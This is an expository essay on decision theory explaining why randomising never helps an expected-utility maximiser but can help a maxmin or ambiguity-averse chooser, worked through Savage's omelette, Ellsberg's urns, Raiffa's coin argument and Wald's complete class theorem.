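# Choosing by lottery: randomised decisions under ambiguity aversion and maximin rules

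## Why a coin never helps an expected-utility maximiser and can help a worst-case chooser

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result of its choice depends on facts it does not know. In a randomised decision, the agent sets the odds of each option, then does whatever a coin, wheel or other device with known probabilities selects. Game theorists and statisticians use such decisions routinely, but theorists disagree about whether an agent with no opponent ever has a reason to randomise. Under the standard account of rational choice, which ranks options by expected utility, it never does. An agent that judges its options by their worst case over several probability distributions sometimes has a reason to randomise. This difference matters for problems as different as Daniel Ellsberg's urns of unknown composition and the quantilizer, a proposed AI design that samples at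 random from its better actions.

### States, acts and expected utility

The usual terms come from Leonard Savage's 1954 book. *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) describes his framework. A state is one way the world might be, outside the agent's control and described in enough detail to settle everything that affects the payoff. An act assigns a payoff to each state. Savage's example, reprinted in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013), is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without inspecting it.

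Savage described the results in words, but to calculate with them we need utilities, which are numbers for how good the agent considers each result. Suppose that a six-egg omelette is worth 10, a five-egg omelette 6 and no omelette 0, and that washing a saucer or wasting a good egg lowers the utility by 1.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 5 |
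| Throw away | 5 | 6 |

An expected-utility maximiser has a single probability distribution p over the states and values an act f by its average utility, E_p[u(f)] = Σ_s p(s)·u(f(s)). A cook who gives the egg a 90 per cent chance of being good values the three acts at 9, 8.6 and 5.1, and so breaks the egg into the bowl.

Now let the cook choose by a lottery over acts, in which act f_i comes up with chance λ_i. So long as the probabilities of the states are the same whatever the device draws, the expected utility of the lottery is

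Σ_s p(s) Σ_i λ_i·u(f_i(s)) = Σ_i λ_i·E_p[u(f_i)]

≤ max_i E_p[u(f_i)].

The first line only changes the order of summation, and the second holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. A fair coin between bowl and saucer is worth 8.8 to this cook, less than the bowl alone. The two sides of the second line are equal only when every act the device might draw ties for best, in which case randomising makes no difference. Battigalli and colleagues give this arithmetic as the whole reason why randomising has no value under expected utility. The same result holds in statistics for decisions made after an observation. Whatever the data, an estimate drawn at random has an expected loss at least as high as that of the best estimate in the draw.

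### The worst case over a set of priors

The argument assumes that the agent has a single probability distribution p, and it may not have one. David Schmeidler, the economist who reopened the subject in the 1980s, began by comparing two coins, as Karni and colleagues recount. The first had landed heads in about half of many tosses, and the second had never been tossed. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for heads on each, but the evidence for the two numbers is very different, and a sensible person might well prefer to bet on the tested coin. An expected-utility maximiser who accepts both probabilities has to treat the two bets as equally good. Decision theorists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty of the second kind, where the agent has no single probability it can confidently defend. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar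 bets with unknown ones.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached its journal in 1989, replaced the single distribution with a prior set C, containing every distribution that the agent takes seriously. The value of an act is its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

The agent picks the act with the highest V, a rule known as maxmin expected utility. If C has one member, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the states, V(f) is the payoff of f in its worst state, and the rule is the one the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for problems without a usable prior.

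The smallest case in which a lottery helps has two states and two acts. Battigalli and colleagues take it from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook. One act yields (1, 0), meaning 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other yields (0, 1). If C contains every prior, each act is worth 0, because some prior puts all its weight on the state where that act yields nothing. A fair coin between them has an expected payoff of 1/2 in each state, and therefore under every prior, so the lottery is worth 1/2. A biased coin that picks the first act with probability λ guarantees only the smaller of λ and 1 − λ, which is less than 1/2.

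The coin can help even when the agent knows something about the probabilities. If the agent is sure that the first state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, each act is worth 0.4 and the fair coin is still worth 0.5. The gain shrinks as the prior set C narrows, and vanishes when C contains only the even prior. The payoffs are already utilities, and the agent values known chances exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does, so the gain does not come from a taste for gambling.

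How much this should impress someone who doubts that coins are worth anything depends on where the rule comes from. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms on preferences, and one of these, which Schmeidler had introduced earlier, is uncertainty aversion:

if the agent is indifferent between f and g, then it likes αf + (1 − α)g at least as much as f, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

A weak preference for mixtures is therefore one of the theory's assumptions, so citing the theorem as independent evidence that mixing is rational would be circular. The case for this axiom has to rest on hedging. Expected utility needs a strong independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the third act may offset the weaknesses of one act but not the other. They keep independence only for mixtures with a constant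 act, which can't offset anything because it pays the same in every state.

The formula also shows when mixing two acts provides a hedge. The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, so V of a mixture is at least the corresponding average of the two acts' values. It is strictly higher unless a single prior in C is worst for both acts. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, worked with a related theory and retained independence for acts he called comonotonic, which never rank two states in opposite orders. Comonotonic acts share a worst state, so when C contains every prior, mixing them does not raise V above the average.

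### The decision as a game against an adversary

The worst case becomes easier to reason about if somebody chooses it. Imagine an adversary who picks a prior from C and whose gain is the agent's loss, which makes the decision a zero-sum game. Write U(λ, p) for the expected utility of lottery λ under prior p. With finitely many states and acts, and a prior set that is closed and convex (it contains its limits and all averages of its members), the minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, states that

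max over λ of min over p of U(λ, p) = min over p of max over λ of U(λ, p).

On the left-hand side, the agent commits to a lottery and the adversary replies with the worst prior for it. The order is reversed on the right, where the adversary commits to a prior and the agent replies with its best act. The prior that solves the right-hand side is the least favourable prior, which minimises the agent's best achievable payoff. *Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) sets out how the two solutions fit together in statistical decisions: the agent's optimal lottery is a best reply to the least favourable prior, and that prior is the worst one for the lottery. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) proves the version for a general set of priors, with a bookie as the adversary.

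In the two-act example the least favourable prior gives each state probability 1/2. Under that prior the first act, the second act and the coin are all worth 1/2, so an expected-utility maximiser who held it would gain nothing by tossing the coin. The coin helps a maxmin agent because under any other prior one of the acts is worth less than 1/2, while the coin is still worth 1/2. Without lotteries the two sides of the equation are no longer equal. An agent restricted to single acts can guarantee only 0, but an adversary who chooses the prior first cannot push the value of the agent's best reply below 1/2. The difference, 1/2, is the value of randomising to a maxmin agent.

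The omelette problem has a gap too. When C contains every prior, the bowl has a worst-case expected utility of 0, and the saucer and the bin each have 5. A cook who uses the saucer with probability 1/5 and throws the egg away with probability 4/5 has an expected utility of 5.8 whether the egg is good or rotten. The least favourable prior gives the egg a 1/5 chance of being good. Under that prior, the saucer and the bin each have an expected utility of 5.8, and the bowl has 2.

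Suppose, though, that the cook does not mind wasting a good egg, so that throwing it away pays 6 in both states. No lottery can then do better, because no act pays more than 6 if the egg is rotten. This is an example of what game theorists call a saddle point in single acts: an act f and a prior p such that f is the best act under p and p is the worst prior for f. A lottery is worth at most its expected utility under p. By linearity, that is at most the expected utility of f under p, which is V(f). The converse follows from the minimax theorem, so for a maxmin agent lotteries are useless exactly when such a saddle point exists. The easiest case to recognise is the one in the altered omelette, where the state in which the act with the best worst case does worst is also the worst state for every other act, so mixing acts provides no hedge.

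### Who sees the draw

All of this assumes that the adversary picks its prior without knowing which act the device has drawn, though it may know the odds. In the two-act example, the agent is still guaranteed 1/2 if the adversary has read the agent's plan and knows that the coin is fair. But if the adversary waits for the coin to land, it can pick the state in which the drawn act pays nothing, so the agent gets 0 each time.

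The two adversaries correspond to two ways of valuing the same lottery. In state-by-state evaluation the agent averages over the lottery's results within each state and then takes the worst case over the prior set:

min over p in C of Σ_i λ_i·E_p[u(f_i)].

In result-by-result evaluation it takes the worst case separately for each result of the lottery and then averages:

Σ_i λ_i · min over p in C of E_p[u(f_i)].

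The first expression gives 1/2 in the example and the second gives 0. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, distinguishes the two as "state-wise" and "support-wise" and treats both as natural. The second is an average of the fixed numbers V(f_i), so the two-line proof from expected utility still shows that no lottery is worth more than its best component. An agent that evaluates lotteries result by result therefore gains nothing from a coin, however averse to ambiguity it is.

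Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model an intermediate case, in which the agent believes that nature picks a set of priors before the agent moves and a prior from that set afterwards. Suppose that the first of the two states has a probability either between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. Nature has already picked the range, but the exact probability can still depend on the draw. Each act alone is worth 0.2. In the lower range, the first act is worth at least 0.2 and the second at least 0.6, for an average of 0.4. The upper range gives the same average with the acts reversed. The coin is therefore worth 0.4, which is double the value of either act alone but less than the 0.5 it would be worth if the probability could not depend on the draw.

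The axiom of uncertainty aversion does not quite settle whether the coin must be tossed before or after the state is fixed. Gilboa and Schmeidler define the mixture αf + (1 − α)g separately within each state, as though the coin were tossed after the state had come about. Reading the axiom as a preference for coins tossed beforehand takes a further step. Battigalli and colleagues think this step is harmless so long as the agent is committed to the act the coin selects, because the chance of each payoff in each state is then the same in either order. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, reject the step because an agent who tosses first ends up holding an ambiguous act however the coin falls, so the toss has not evened out payoffs across states.

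As Grünwald and Halpern point out, the adversary is a fiction in most applications. An agent who knows only that the true distribution lies in C prepares for the worst without supposing that anyone is trying to cause it, which makes it harder to say what the adversary "sees". Grünwald and Halpern analyse a bookie who may or may not learn an observation about the world before choosing. Their analysis involves no coin toss, but their conclusion that "the right decision depends on the game being played" also applies to a lottery over acts. In that case, the game depends on whether the agent keeps to the worst case it computed before the toss or computes a new one for the act the toss selects.

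An agent is dynamically consistent if, after receiving news such as the result of a coin toss, it still wants to carry out the plan that was best beforehand. Suppose an agent values the even lottery at 1/2, sees the coin land heads, and then applies the maxmin rule afresh. It now holds an act worth 0, and if offered a second toss, it will prefer that to carrying out the act chosen by the first.

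## Raiffa's coin and the urn of unknown composition

In the two-act example, the coin helps an agent that dislikes ambiguity. In a 1961 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Howard Raiffa, co-author of the textbook that supplied the example, used the same coin to argue against ambiguity aversion. He applied it to a choice between two urns that Daniel Ellsberg had described in the same issue.

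### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour. The unknown urn may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people do not mind which colour they bet on. Ellsberg then asks which urn they would choose for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. Judging from many answers collected "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", he reports that a majority prefer the known urn for both bets.

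No single probability fits these two preferences. Let r be the agent's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If the agent prefers the known urn for a bet on red, r must be below 1/2. If it also prefers the known urn for a bet on black, 1 − r must be below 1/2, so r must be above 1/2. The size of the prize and the agent's attitude to risk make no difference, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both bets, and no single probability fits their preferences either.

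Ellsberg found that the pattern hardly changed when people had seen a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn, though they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn. He also reported that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage, stood by such choices after seeing that the choices violated Savage's axioms.

Maxmin expected utility accounts for the pattern. If the prior set includes chances of red both above and below one half, a bet on either colour is worth less from the unknown urn than from the known one. In his 1962 doctoral thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, Ellsberg (2001) proposed a similar rule, which averages an act's expected utility under a best estimate with its lowest expected utility over a set of reasonable distributions. Suppose winning has utility 1, the best estimate of the chance of red is 1/2, the set runs from 1/4 to 3/4, and the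 two parts have equal weight. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn is then worth 3/8, the same as for a maxmin agent whose prior set runs from 3/8 to 5/8. Arguments about the maxmin rule therefore also apply to Ellsberg's.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa's argument, as Ellsberg recounts it, begins after someone has drawn a ball from the unknown urn but before anyone has seen its colour. You then toss a fair coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the ball is red, you win on heads, and if it is black, you win on tails. Your chance of winning is therefore 1/2 whatever the urn contains, the same as with the known urn. Anyone who may choose the colour can choose it by coin toss, so a free choice of colour from the unknown urn should be worth at least as much as a bet on the known urn, and there is no reason to pay extra for the known one.

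Raiffa tried this on classes at the Harvard Business School and on graduate students of statistics. Most began by offering far more to bet on a colour of their choice from the known urn than from the unknown one, for example $35 against $5. He reported that after he explained the coin argument, they eventually offered the same for both.

The argument depends on state-by-state evaluation, and it establishes less than Raiffa wanted. Using the coin to bet on the unknown urn is only as good as betting on the known urn, so a person who still picks the known urn loses nothing. The argument shows that this choice is a mistake only if the known urn's odds are at least slightly worse than even.

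### Forty-nine white balls

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, make this change. Their known urn has 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and their unknown urn has 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent may bet on white, green or yellow, but not on red. Betting on white still fits no single prior. Green and yellow have probabilities that add up to 1, so one of them has a probability of at least 1/2, and a bet on that colour is better than a bet on white. The coin now does strictly better than white too, as the chances of winning show:

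| Option | Unknown urn yields green | Unknown urn yields yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on white | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Bet on green | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on yellow | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between green and yellow | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither green nor yellow dominates white, because each of them loses in one of the two states. The coin beats white in both.

The table has only two states because it treats the known urn as a device with known odds, like the coin. If the state also included the draw from the known urn, white would win with certainty in some states and the coin would not dominate it. But an agent that cares only about its chances of winning and accepts the stated odds, as the maxmin agent does, does not need this finer description.

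Suppose that the agent's prior set gives green a chance between 0.25 and 0.75. If the menu has only the three plain bets, the agent values green and yellow at 0.25 each and white at 0.49, so it bets on white. If the menu also includes the coin, the agent values the coin at 0.50 and chooses it. A maxmin agent therefore agrees with Raiffa that nobody should bet on white when a fair coin is on offer. An expected-utility maximiser would not bet on white either, but it can avoid that mistake without the coin, whereas the maxmin agent needs it. Raiffa's objection is therefore an argument against the choice of urn, not against the preference for lotteries.

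According to Kuzmics and colleagues, whether such an agent may bet on white depends only on whether the options include tossing the coin and committing to its result. Their remark applies to every rule that never picks an act when another available act is better in every state. Most standard models of ambiguity aversion satisfy this condition, which decision theorists call monotonicity.

### Wald's complete class theorem

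The urn example illustrates a general result that Abraham Wald proved for statistics in 1947. A class of decision procedures is complete if, for every procedure outside it, the class contains a better one. Roughly, Wald showed that the procedures that are best under some prior form a complete class. So even a statistician who believes in no prior loses nothing by considering only these procedures. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, state the version relevant here, which applies to problems with finitely many states and acts. If a choice is not best under any prior, some lottery over the available acts is better in every state. This follows from a 1984 lemma by the game theorist David Pearce.

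The minimax theorem explains why. Take an act f that is not best under any prior, and imagine a game in which the agent's payoff is its gain over f. If the adversary has to commit to a prior p, the agent can always reply with an act that does better than f under p. The adversary therefore cannot hold the gain down to zero:

min over p of max over λ of [U(λ, p) − E_p[u(f)]] > 0.

Here p can be any distribution over the states, not only one in the agent's prior set. By the minimax theorem, the agent can secure the same gain when it chooses its lottery before p is chosen. Some single lottery λ therefore has a positive gain over f under every p. This includes each p that puts all its weight on one state, so λ beats f in every state. In the urn problem, f is the bet on white. The better of the bets on green and yellow beats white by at least 0.01 under every prior, so a single lottery must beat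 white by 0.01 in both states, and the fair coin does.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applies the theorem to ambiguity aversion. An agent that can randomise at no cost, and keeps to the result, can choose any lottery over its acts. If its rule is monotone, it never picks an option that one of these lotteries beats in every state, so by the theorem its choice is best under some prior. Even an agent whose ranking of acts fits no single prior therefore "always chooses as if she was a subjective expected utility maximizer". Kuzmics notes that this holds even for Wald's own minimax rule.

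For a maxmin agent, the least favourable prior can serve as the "as if" prior. In both the urn problem and the two-act example, this prior assigns equal probabilities. Someone who sees only that the agent bet on green cannot tell whether it believed the chances were even or tossed a coin because it had no belief about them.

### What is left of ambiguity aversion

The theorem covers choices from a menu that contains every lottery, so ambiguity aversion can still matter when some lotteries are missing or have a price. Suppose green's chance is between 0.25 and 0.75, and a maxmin agent can bet only on green or yellow and has no way to randomise. That agent would give up as much as 0.25 in utility for a fair coin and a guarantee that someone would carry out the result, while an expected-utility maximiser would give up nothing. Kuzmics and colleagues expect this kind of demand for randomising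 devices from people who are not satisfied that they can make random choices and stick to them.

The agent's "as if" prior can also change with the payoffs, whereas an expected-utility maximiser keeps the same prior. Suppose that the agent treats every prior as possible, and that a correct bet pays 1 on green and 2 on yellow. Its best lottery bets on green with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3, and the least favourable prior also gives green a probability of 2/3. If green pays 2 and yellow pays 1, both probabilities fall to 1/3.

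However, this difference is hard to defend if both bets depend on the same ball. The two lotteries together guarantee 4/3, but betting on yellow where yellow pays 2, and on green where green pays 2, yields 2 whichever ball is drawn. A maxmin agent that treated the two bets as one problem would choose the second plan, as would an expected-utility maximiser with an even prior. The theorem thus applies to the whole plan, and an agent that solves its problems separately can make a combination of choices that no single prior supports.

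Ambiguity aversion can also lose its distinctive effect when nobody tosses a coin. Economists have used it to explain why many people stay out of the stock market. Greinecker and Kuzmics illustrate this explanation with an asset that will be worth either 1 or −1. A trader can buy or short-sell up to one unit. If a maxmin trader puts the chance of the good result between 1/4 and 3/4, the asset's expected value ranges from −1/2 to 1/2. At any price in between, buying and short-selling each bring an expected loss under the worst-case probability, so the trader stays out. A risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser would trade at every price but one.

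But suppose the trader can place a limit order, an instruction given before the price is known to trade at some prices and not at others. Let the price be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and let it carry no information about the asset's value. A trader who decides price by price, and stays out between −1/2 and 1/2, makes 0.375 on average whether the asset turns out good or bad. An order to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above it makes 0.5 on average in both cases. It buys half the time, at an average price of −1/2, and sells half the time, at an average of 1/2, so the asset's value cancels out. The fluctuating price thus provides the same hedge as the coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove more generally that any limit order that an expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk could never choose is worse in every state than some other single order,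 even when the trader does not know how prices are related to values.

The results show that ambiguity aversion makes no difference to behaviour when the agent can hedge freely, by lottery or by some substitute, and carries the hedge through. They do not show that it makes no difference in general. The dispute about the urns is then about whether Ellsberg's chooser met these conditions.

### Whether the chooser may pick the colour

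Ellsberg anticipated the coin in a footnote to his original article. He notes that his questions never let the reader choose both a colour and an urn, or see the full set of bets in advance. If these conditions were changed, he concedes, the reader could toss a coin to pick the colour, and this "might affect your choices".

This reply works for the questions he asked. Tossing a coin to choose between red from the known urn and red from the unknown one hedges nothing. If red's chance in the unknown urn could be as low as 0, the coin guarantees only a 1/4 chance of winning, while the known urn gives 1/2. The known urn is also the best choice for an expected-utility maximiser who thinks red unlikely in the unknown urn, so by Wald's theorem no lottery on that menu can beat it. The same holds for the question about black if the maximiser thinks black unlikely. Each answer fits some prior, but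 no single prior fits both. The reply would work even if the known urn had only 49 winning balls.

It does not help with the version by Kuzmics and colleagues, where green and yellow are both available. It also fails if the chooser knows that both of Ellsberg's questions are coming and that a fair coin will decide which answer counts. If the known urn contains 49 red balls, 49 black ones and two blanks, using it for both questions wins with probability 0.49, while using the unknown urn for both wins with probability 0.50 whatever it contains, because the experimenter's coin now picks the colour. The reply therefore requires that the reader not know what other bets will follow. Kuzmics and colleagues asked each subject for only one paid choice, which rules out this kind of hedging.

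Ellsberg developed the point in his thesis. Raiffa had always let his students choose the colour, so their change of mind was not evidence about a bet on a fixed colour. Ellsberg conjectured that the same students, if offered only a bet on red from the unknown urn, might well go back to bidding $5, because tossing a coin could not remove the ambiguity from that bet. He added that he would pay as much for such a bet as for one on the known urn if he knew that the person offering it had tossed a coin to decide which colour to offer. He was unwilling to pay full price for a bet on a colour chosen by a process he knew nothing about.

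On this reply, ambiguity aversion remains defensible in many ordinary decisions, since most uncertain prospects do not come with an exact opposite. A patient considering an untried drug, for example, is seldom offered another that works exactly when the first one fails. But this defence depends on the options being limited in this way, and it leaves an agent with a free choice of colour and a usable coin no reason to pay more for the known urn.

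Raiffa also had a version in which he supplied the coin himself. It uses another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Raiffa then offers two options:

- Option A: if the coin lands heads, you bet on red; if tails, on black or yellow.
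- Option B: if the coin lands heads, you bet on black; if tails, on red or yellow.

Raiffa argues that you must prefer A, since you prefer its bet however the coin lands. But whether the ball is red, black or yellow, each option wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give an even chance of winning. He concludes that you must give up the original preferences.

Ellsberg keeps the preferences and denies that they commit him to A. Raiffa had called A better "by strict dominance", but dominance compares payoffs state by state, and here a state must specify both the colour and the result of the toss. Of the six combinations, A pays more in two, B pays more in two, and they tie in the other two, so neither dominates. Under the maxmin rule, the ranking depends on how the agent evaluates lotteries. If the agent finds the minimum expected payoff for each result of the toss and then averages,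 A is worth 1/2 and B only 1/6. If the agent first averages over the toss for each colour and then takes the minimum, both are worth 1/2, and the agent is indifferent, as Ellsberg was.

Ellsberg accepts that his answer requires giving up the independence axiom for lotteries whose prizes are ambiguous bets, since he can be indifferent between two such bets and still prefer a coin toss between them to either. For someone who holds the axiom as firmly as Raiffa did, this is reason enough to reject the urn preferences. But Gilboa and Schmeidler use hedging to argue against the axiom in exactly these cases, so appealing to the axiom does not settle the matter.

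Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, models how the size of a menu affects its value. The agent values a menu by its best lottery, giving weight δ to state-by-state evaluation and 1 − δ to result-by-result evaluation. If the agent considers every prior possible, a bet on a fixed colour from the unknown urn is worth 0, which is 1/2 less than the same bet on the known urn. If the agent may choose the colour, the bet on the unknown urn is worth δ/2, and the gap narrows to (1 − δ)/2. The gap closes only when δ is 1, the value Raiffa took for granted.

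Saito lists two further replies to Raiffa, which apply even when the chooser may pick the colour. The first is that the coin may not remove the ambiguity, and the second is that the agent may not follow its result. For example, someone who slightly prefers to bet on red may refuse to bet on black when the coin toss selects it.

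## When the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn

Raiffa's coin works as a hedge because it joins two bets in one plan, and Raiffa values the plan as a whole. An agent who tosses the coin first goes through the plan one step at a time. Take the unknown urn again, let a winning bet pay 1, and suppose that the agent puts the chance of red, r, between 1/4 and 3/4. It plans to bet on red after heads and on black after tails. After heads it holds a bet on red, worth 1/4 under the maxmin rule, and after tails a bet on black, also worth 1/4. The two ways of evaluating lotteries disagree about what the toss is worth:

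- State by state: min over r of [½·r + ½·(1 − r)] = 1/2.
- Result by result: ½·(min r) + ½·(min (1 − r)) = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

The second figure is no more than either bet is worth without the coin.

In Raiffa's own version, the unseen ball is already out of the urn, so nobody can choose it to suit the coin. But the agent's position after the toss is the same, because it still does not know the colour. The ambiguity would disappear only if the agent learned the colour before the result of the toss. For example, it could sign a slip that reads "red on heads, black on tails", see a red ball, and then watch the toss with a known 1/2 chance of winning. The agent therefore cares about the order in which it learns the colour and the result. An early coin is one whose result the agent learns before the state, and a late coin is one whose result it learns afterwards. Everyone in this debate agrees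 that the late coin is worth 1/2.

### The coin as part of the state

In Savage's framework the result of a toss is one more fact outside the agent's control, so it can go into the description of the state. The urn problem then has four states, and the plan wins in two of them:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | Win | Lose |
| Black ball | Lose | Win |

The agent now needs a set of priors over all four states. One possible set contains only priors that make the coin fair and give red the same chance after heads as after tails. The plan wins with probability 1/2 under each of them. A second set also makes the coin fair, but lets the chance of red after heads and the chance of red after tails vary separately between 1/4 and 3/4. Its worst prior for the plan sets the chance of red at 1/4 after heads and 3/4 after tails, so the plan wins with probability 1/4. The two evaluations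 differ because only the second set lets the urn's worst case depend on the coin.

Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey argued in *Uncertainty Aversion and Preference for Randomisation* (1996) that an ambiguity-averse agent need not strictly prefer the coin once the coin is part of the state. Peter Klibanoff replied in *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion* (2001) that such arguments rely on agents who do not treat the coin as independent of the urn. An agent passes Klibanoff's test for independence if, within each colour, the agent is willing to replace any gamble on the coin with the sure amount it is worth. The second prior set fails this test. Under its worst prior, red with heads has probability 1/8 and red with tails 3/8, so an agent who saw a red ball would conclude that the coin had probably landed tails.

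Eichberger and Kelsey worked with Schmeidler's related theory, which gives each event a single weight and does not require the weights of opposite events to add up to 1. An agent is ambiguity averse in this theory if, for any events A and B, the weights of "A or B" and "A and B" together are at least as large as the weights of A and B together. Let red and black each have weight v, and let A be the event that the plan wins and B the event that the coin lands heads. "A or B" happens if the ball is black or the coin lands heads. It is certain after heads and has weight v after tails, for a total of 1/2 + v/2. "A and B" is a red ball with heads, which has weight v/2. Since heads has weight 1/2, the condition becomes

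weight of winning + 1/2 ≤ (1/2 + v/2) + v/2,

so the plan has a weight of at most v and is worth no more than a single bet. Klibanoff's independence requires the plan to have weight 1/2. Both requirements can hold only if v is 1/2, in which case the agent is not averse to ambiguity at all. Klibanoff proved this collapse into expected utility in general and concluded that Schmeidler's theory is the wrong one for problems with independent coins. Maxmin expected utility does not have the same difficulty, because its prior set can leave out every prior that links the coin to the urn.

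Klibanoff's argument is stronger for an ordinary coin and an ordinary urn. Nothing connects the coin with the proportions in the urn, so a prior set that connects them misdescribes the problem. Saito suggests that result-by-result evaluation makes more sense if the colour is settled after the toss. But if the proportions are already fixed and the draw is blind, the chance of red does not depend on the coin, even when the draw comes later. It could depend on the coin only if someone who had seen the result of the toss could change the urn or pick the ball.

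### Models between the two values

Several theorists have built models in which the agent may give the early coin some other value. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, explain that the standard framework does not allow this because it assumes that the coin resolves after the state. That assumption is harmless for expected utility but excludes plausible patterns of ambiguity aversion. In their model, the coin resolves before the state.

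Saito's parameter δ, the weight on state-by-state evaluation, is the simplest of these devices. In the 2014 model, an agent with a menu A of acts values it at

U(A) = max over λ of [δ·V(Σ_i λ_i·f_i) + (1 − δ)·Σ_i λ_i·V(f_i)],

where V is the maxmin value and Σ_i λ_i·f_i is the act that pays, in each state, the average of what the acts pay there. With the urn above, the menu of red and black is worth δ/2 + (1 − δ)/4, or 1/4 + δ/4. People can randomise in their heads, where nobody can observe them, so Saito infers δ from choices between menus. An agent restricted to red has 1/4, so it would give up δ/4 to be allowed to choose the colour.

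In the 2011 version, Saito applies the formula directly to lotteries and compares Raiffa's coin with a coin that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In every state, both give an even chance of 1. An agent with δ = 1 is therefore indifferent between tossing for an ambiguous bet and tossing for money. An agent with a lower δ prefers to toss for money, because no ambiguity remains after that toss. δ can also be negative in this version, and the agent then dislikes the early coin. At δ = −0.2, Raiffa's coin is worth 0.2, less than either bet alone.

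Saito treats δ as a subjective belief about whether the coin removes the ambiguity, and accepts both extreme beliefs as legitimate. It is hard to accept that both are legitimate for a particular urn, since either someone can adjust the ball in response to the coin or nobody can. An intermediate δ is easier to defend if the agent is unsure which is true. With probability δ nobody can adjust the ball, and the coin is worth 1/2; otherwise it is worth only 1/4.

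The double maxmin model of Ke and Zhang describes this partial dependence in more detail. If 𝓜 is the collection from which nature picks its set of priors M before the agent moves, a lottery is worth

min over M in 𝓜 of Σ_i λ_i · (min over p in M of E_p[u(f_i)]).

If 𝓜 contains only one set, the formula gives result-by-result evaluation. If every M contains a single prior, nature has no choice left after the toss, and the formula gives state-by-state evaluation. Akita and Nakamura point out that Saito's formula is also a special case. For the urn, we get δ = 1/2 if nature picks a range of width 1/4 for the chance of red, anywhere from [1/4, 1/2] to [1/2, 3/4]. In the lowest range, red is worth 1/4 and black 1/2, for an average of 3/8. Every other range gives the same average, as does Saito's formula.

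Akita and Nakamura's own model goes the other way. Their agent picks the prior set it will use, as though it could talk itself out of some of its doubts, and narrower sets cost more. The value of a lottery is

max over M in 𝓜 of [Σ_i λ_i · (min over p in M of E_p[u(f_i)]) − c(M)],

where c(M) is the cost. The agent has to use one set for the whole lottery, which is why it may dislike the toss. In one of their examples, changing the set costs nothing, and the agent can choose any range of width 1/2 for the chance of the first state. For a bet on that state it chooses the range from 1/2 to 1, and for a bet on the other state the range from 0 to 1/2, so each bet is worth 1/2. No single range suits both bets, and a fair coin between them is worth only 1/4. Until someone offers it a lottery, this agent is indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximiser with an even prior.

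Akita and Nakamura motivate the dislike with bets on whether it is at least 20°C in Athens and in Beijing, for someone who knows neither city. Each bet depends on one temperature, but tossing a coin between them makes the payoff depend on both. If the two chances can each be anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, the same prior is worst for both bets, so the coin is worth 1/4 even when evaluated state by state and offers no hedge. Raiffa's case differs because red and black depend on the same ball, so a coin between them adds no ambiguous event. Akita and Nakamura accept that the special role they give to early lotteries does not extend to experiments with Ellsberg's two-colour urn.

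### Tossing again

Suppose now that the agent has the right beliefs about the coin. Its prior set keeps the coin and the urn independent, and it evaluates the early coin state by state at 1/2. It tosses the coin, which lands heads. If the agent now applies the maxmin rule afresh, it prefers a second toss to its bet on red, as in the two-act example. The second toss and every later one also leave it with a bet worth 1/4, so it keeps tossing and never places a bet. If each toss lowers its utility by 0.01, the agent still prefers to toss, and after 50 tosses it has lost 1/2, the full value it gave the coin. It also keeps tossing at any other loss per toss below 1/4.

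An expected-utility maximiser cannot get into this position, because it never values a toss above the better of the two bets. A deadline gets the maxmin agent out of it. After the last permitted toss, the agent can only choose red or black and finds them equally good, so it has no reason not to follow the result. Any earlier tosses were wasted, because the agent acts only on the last one.

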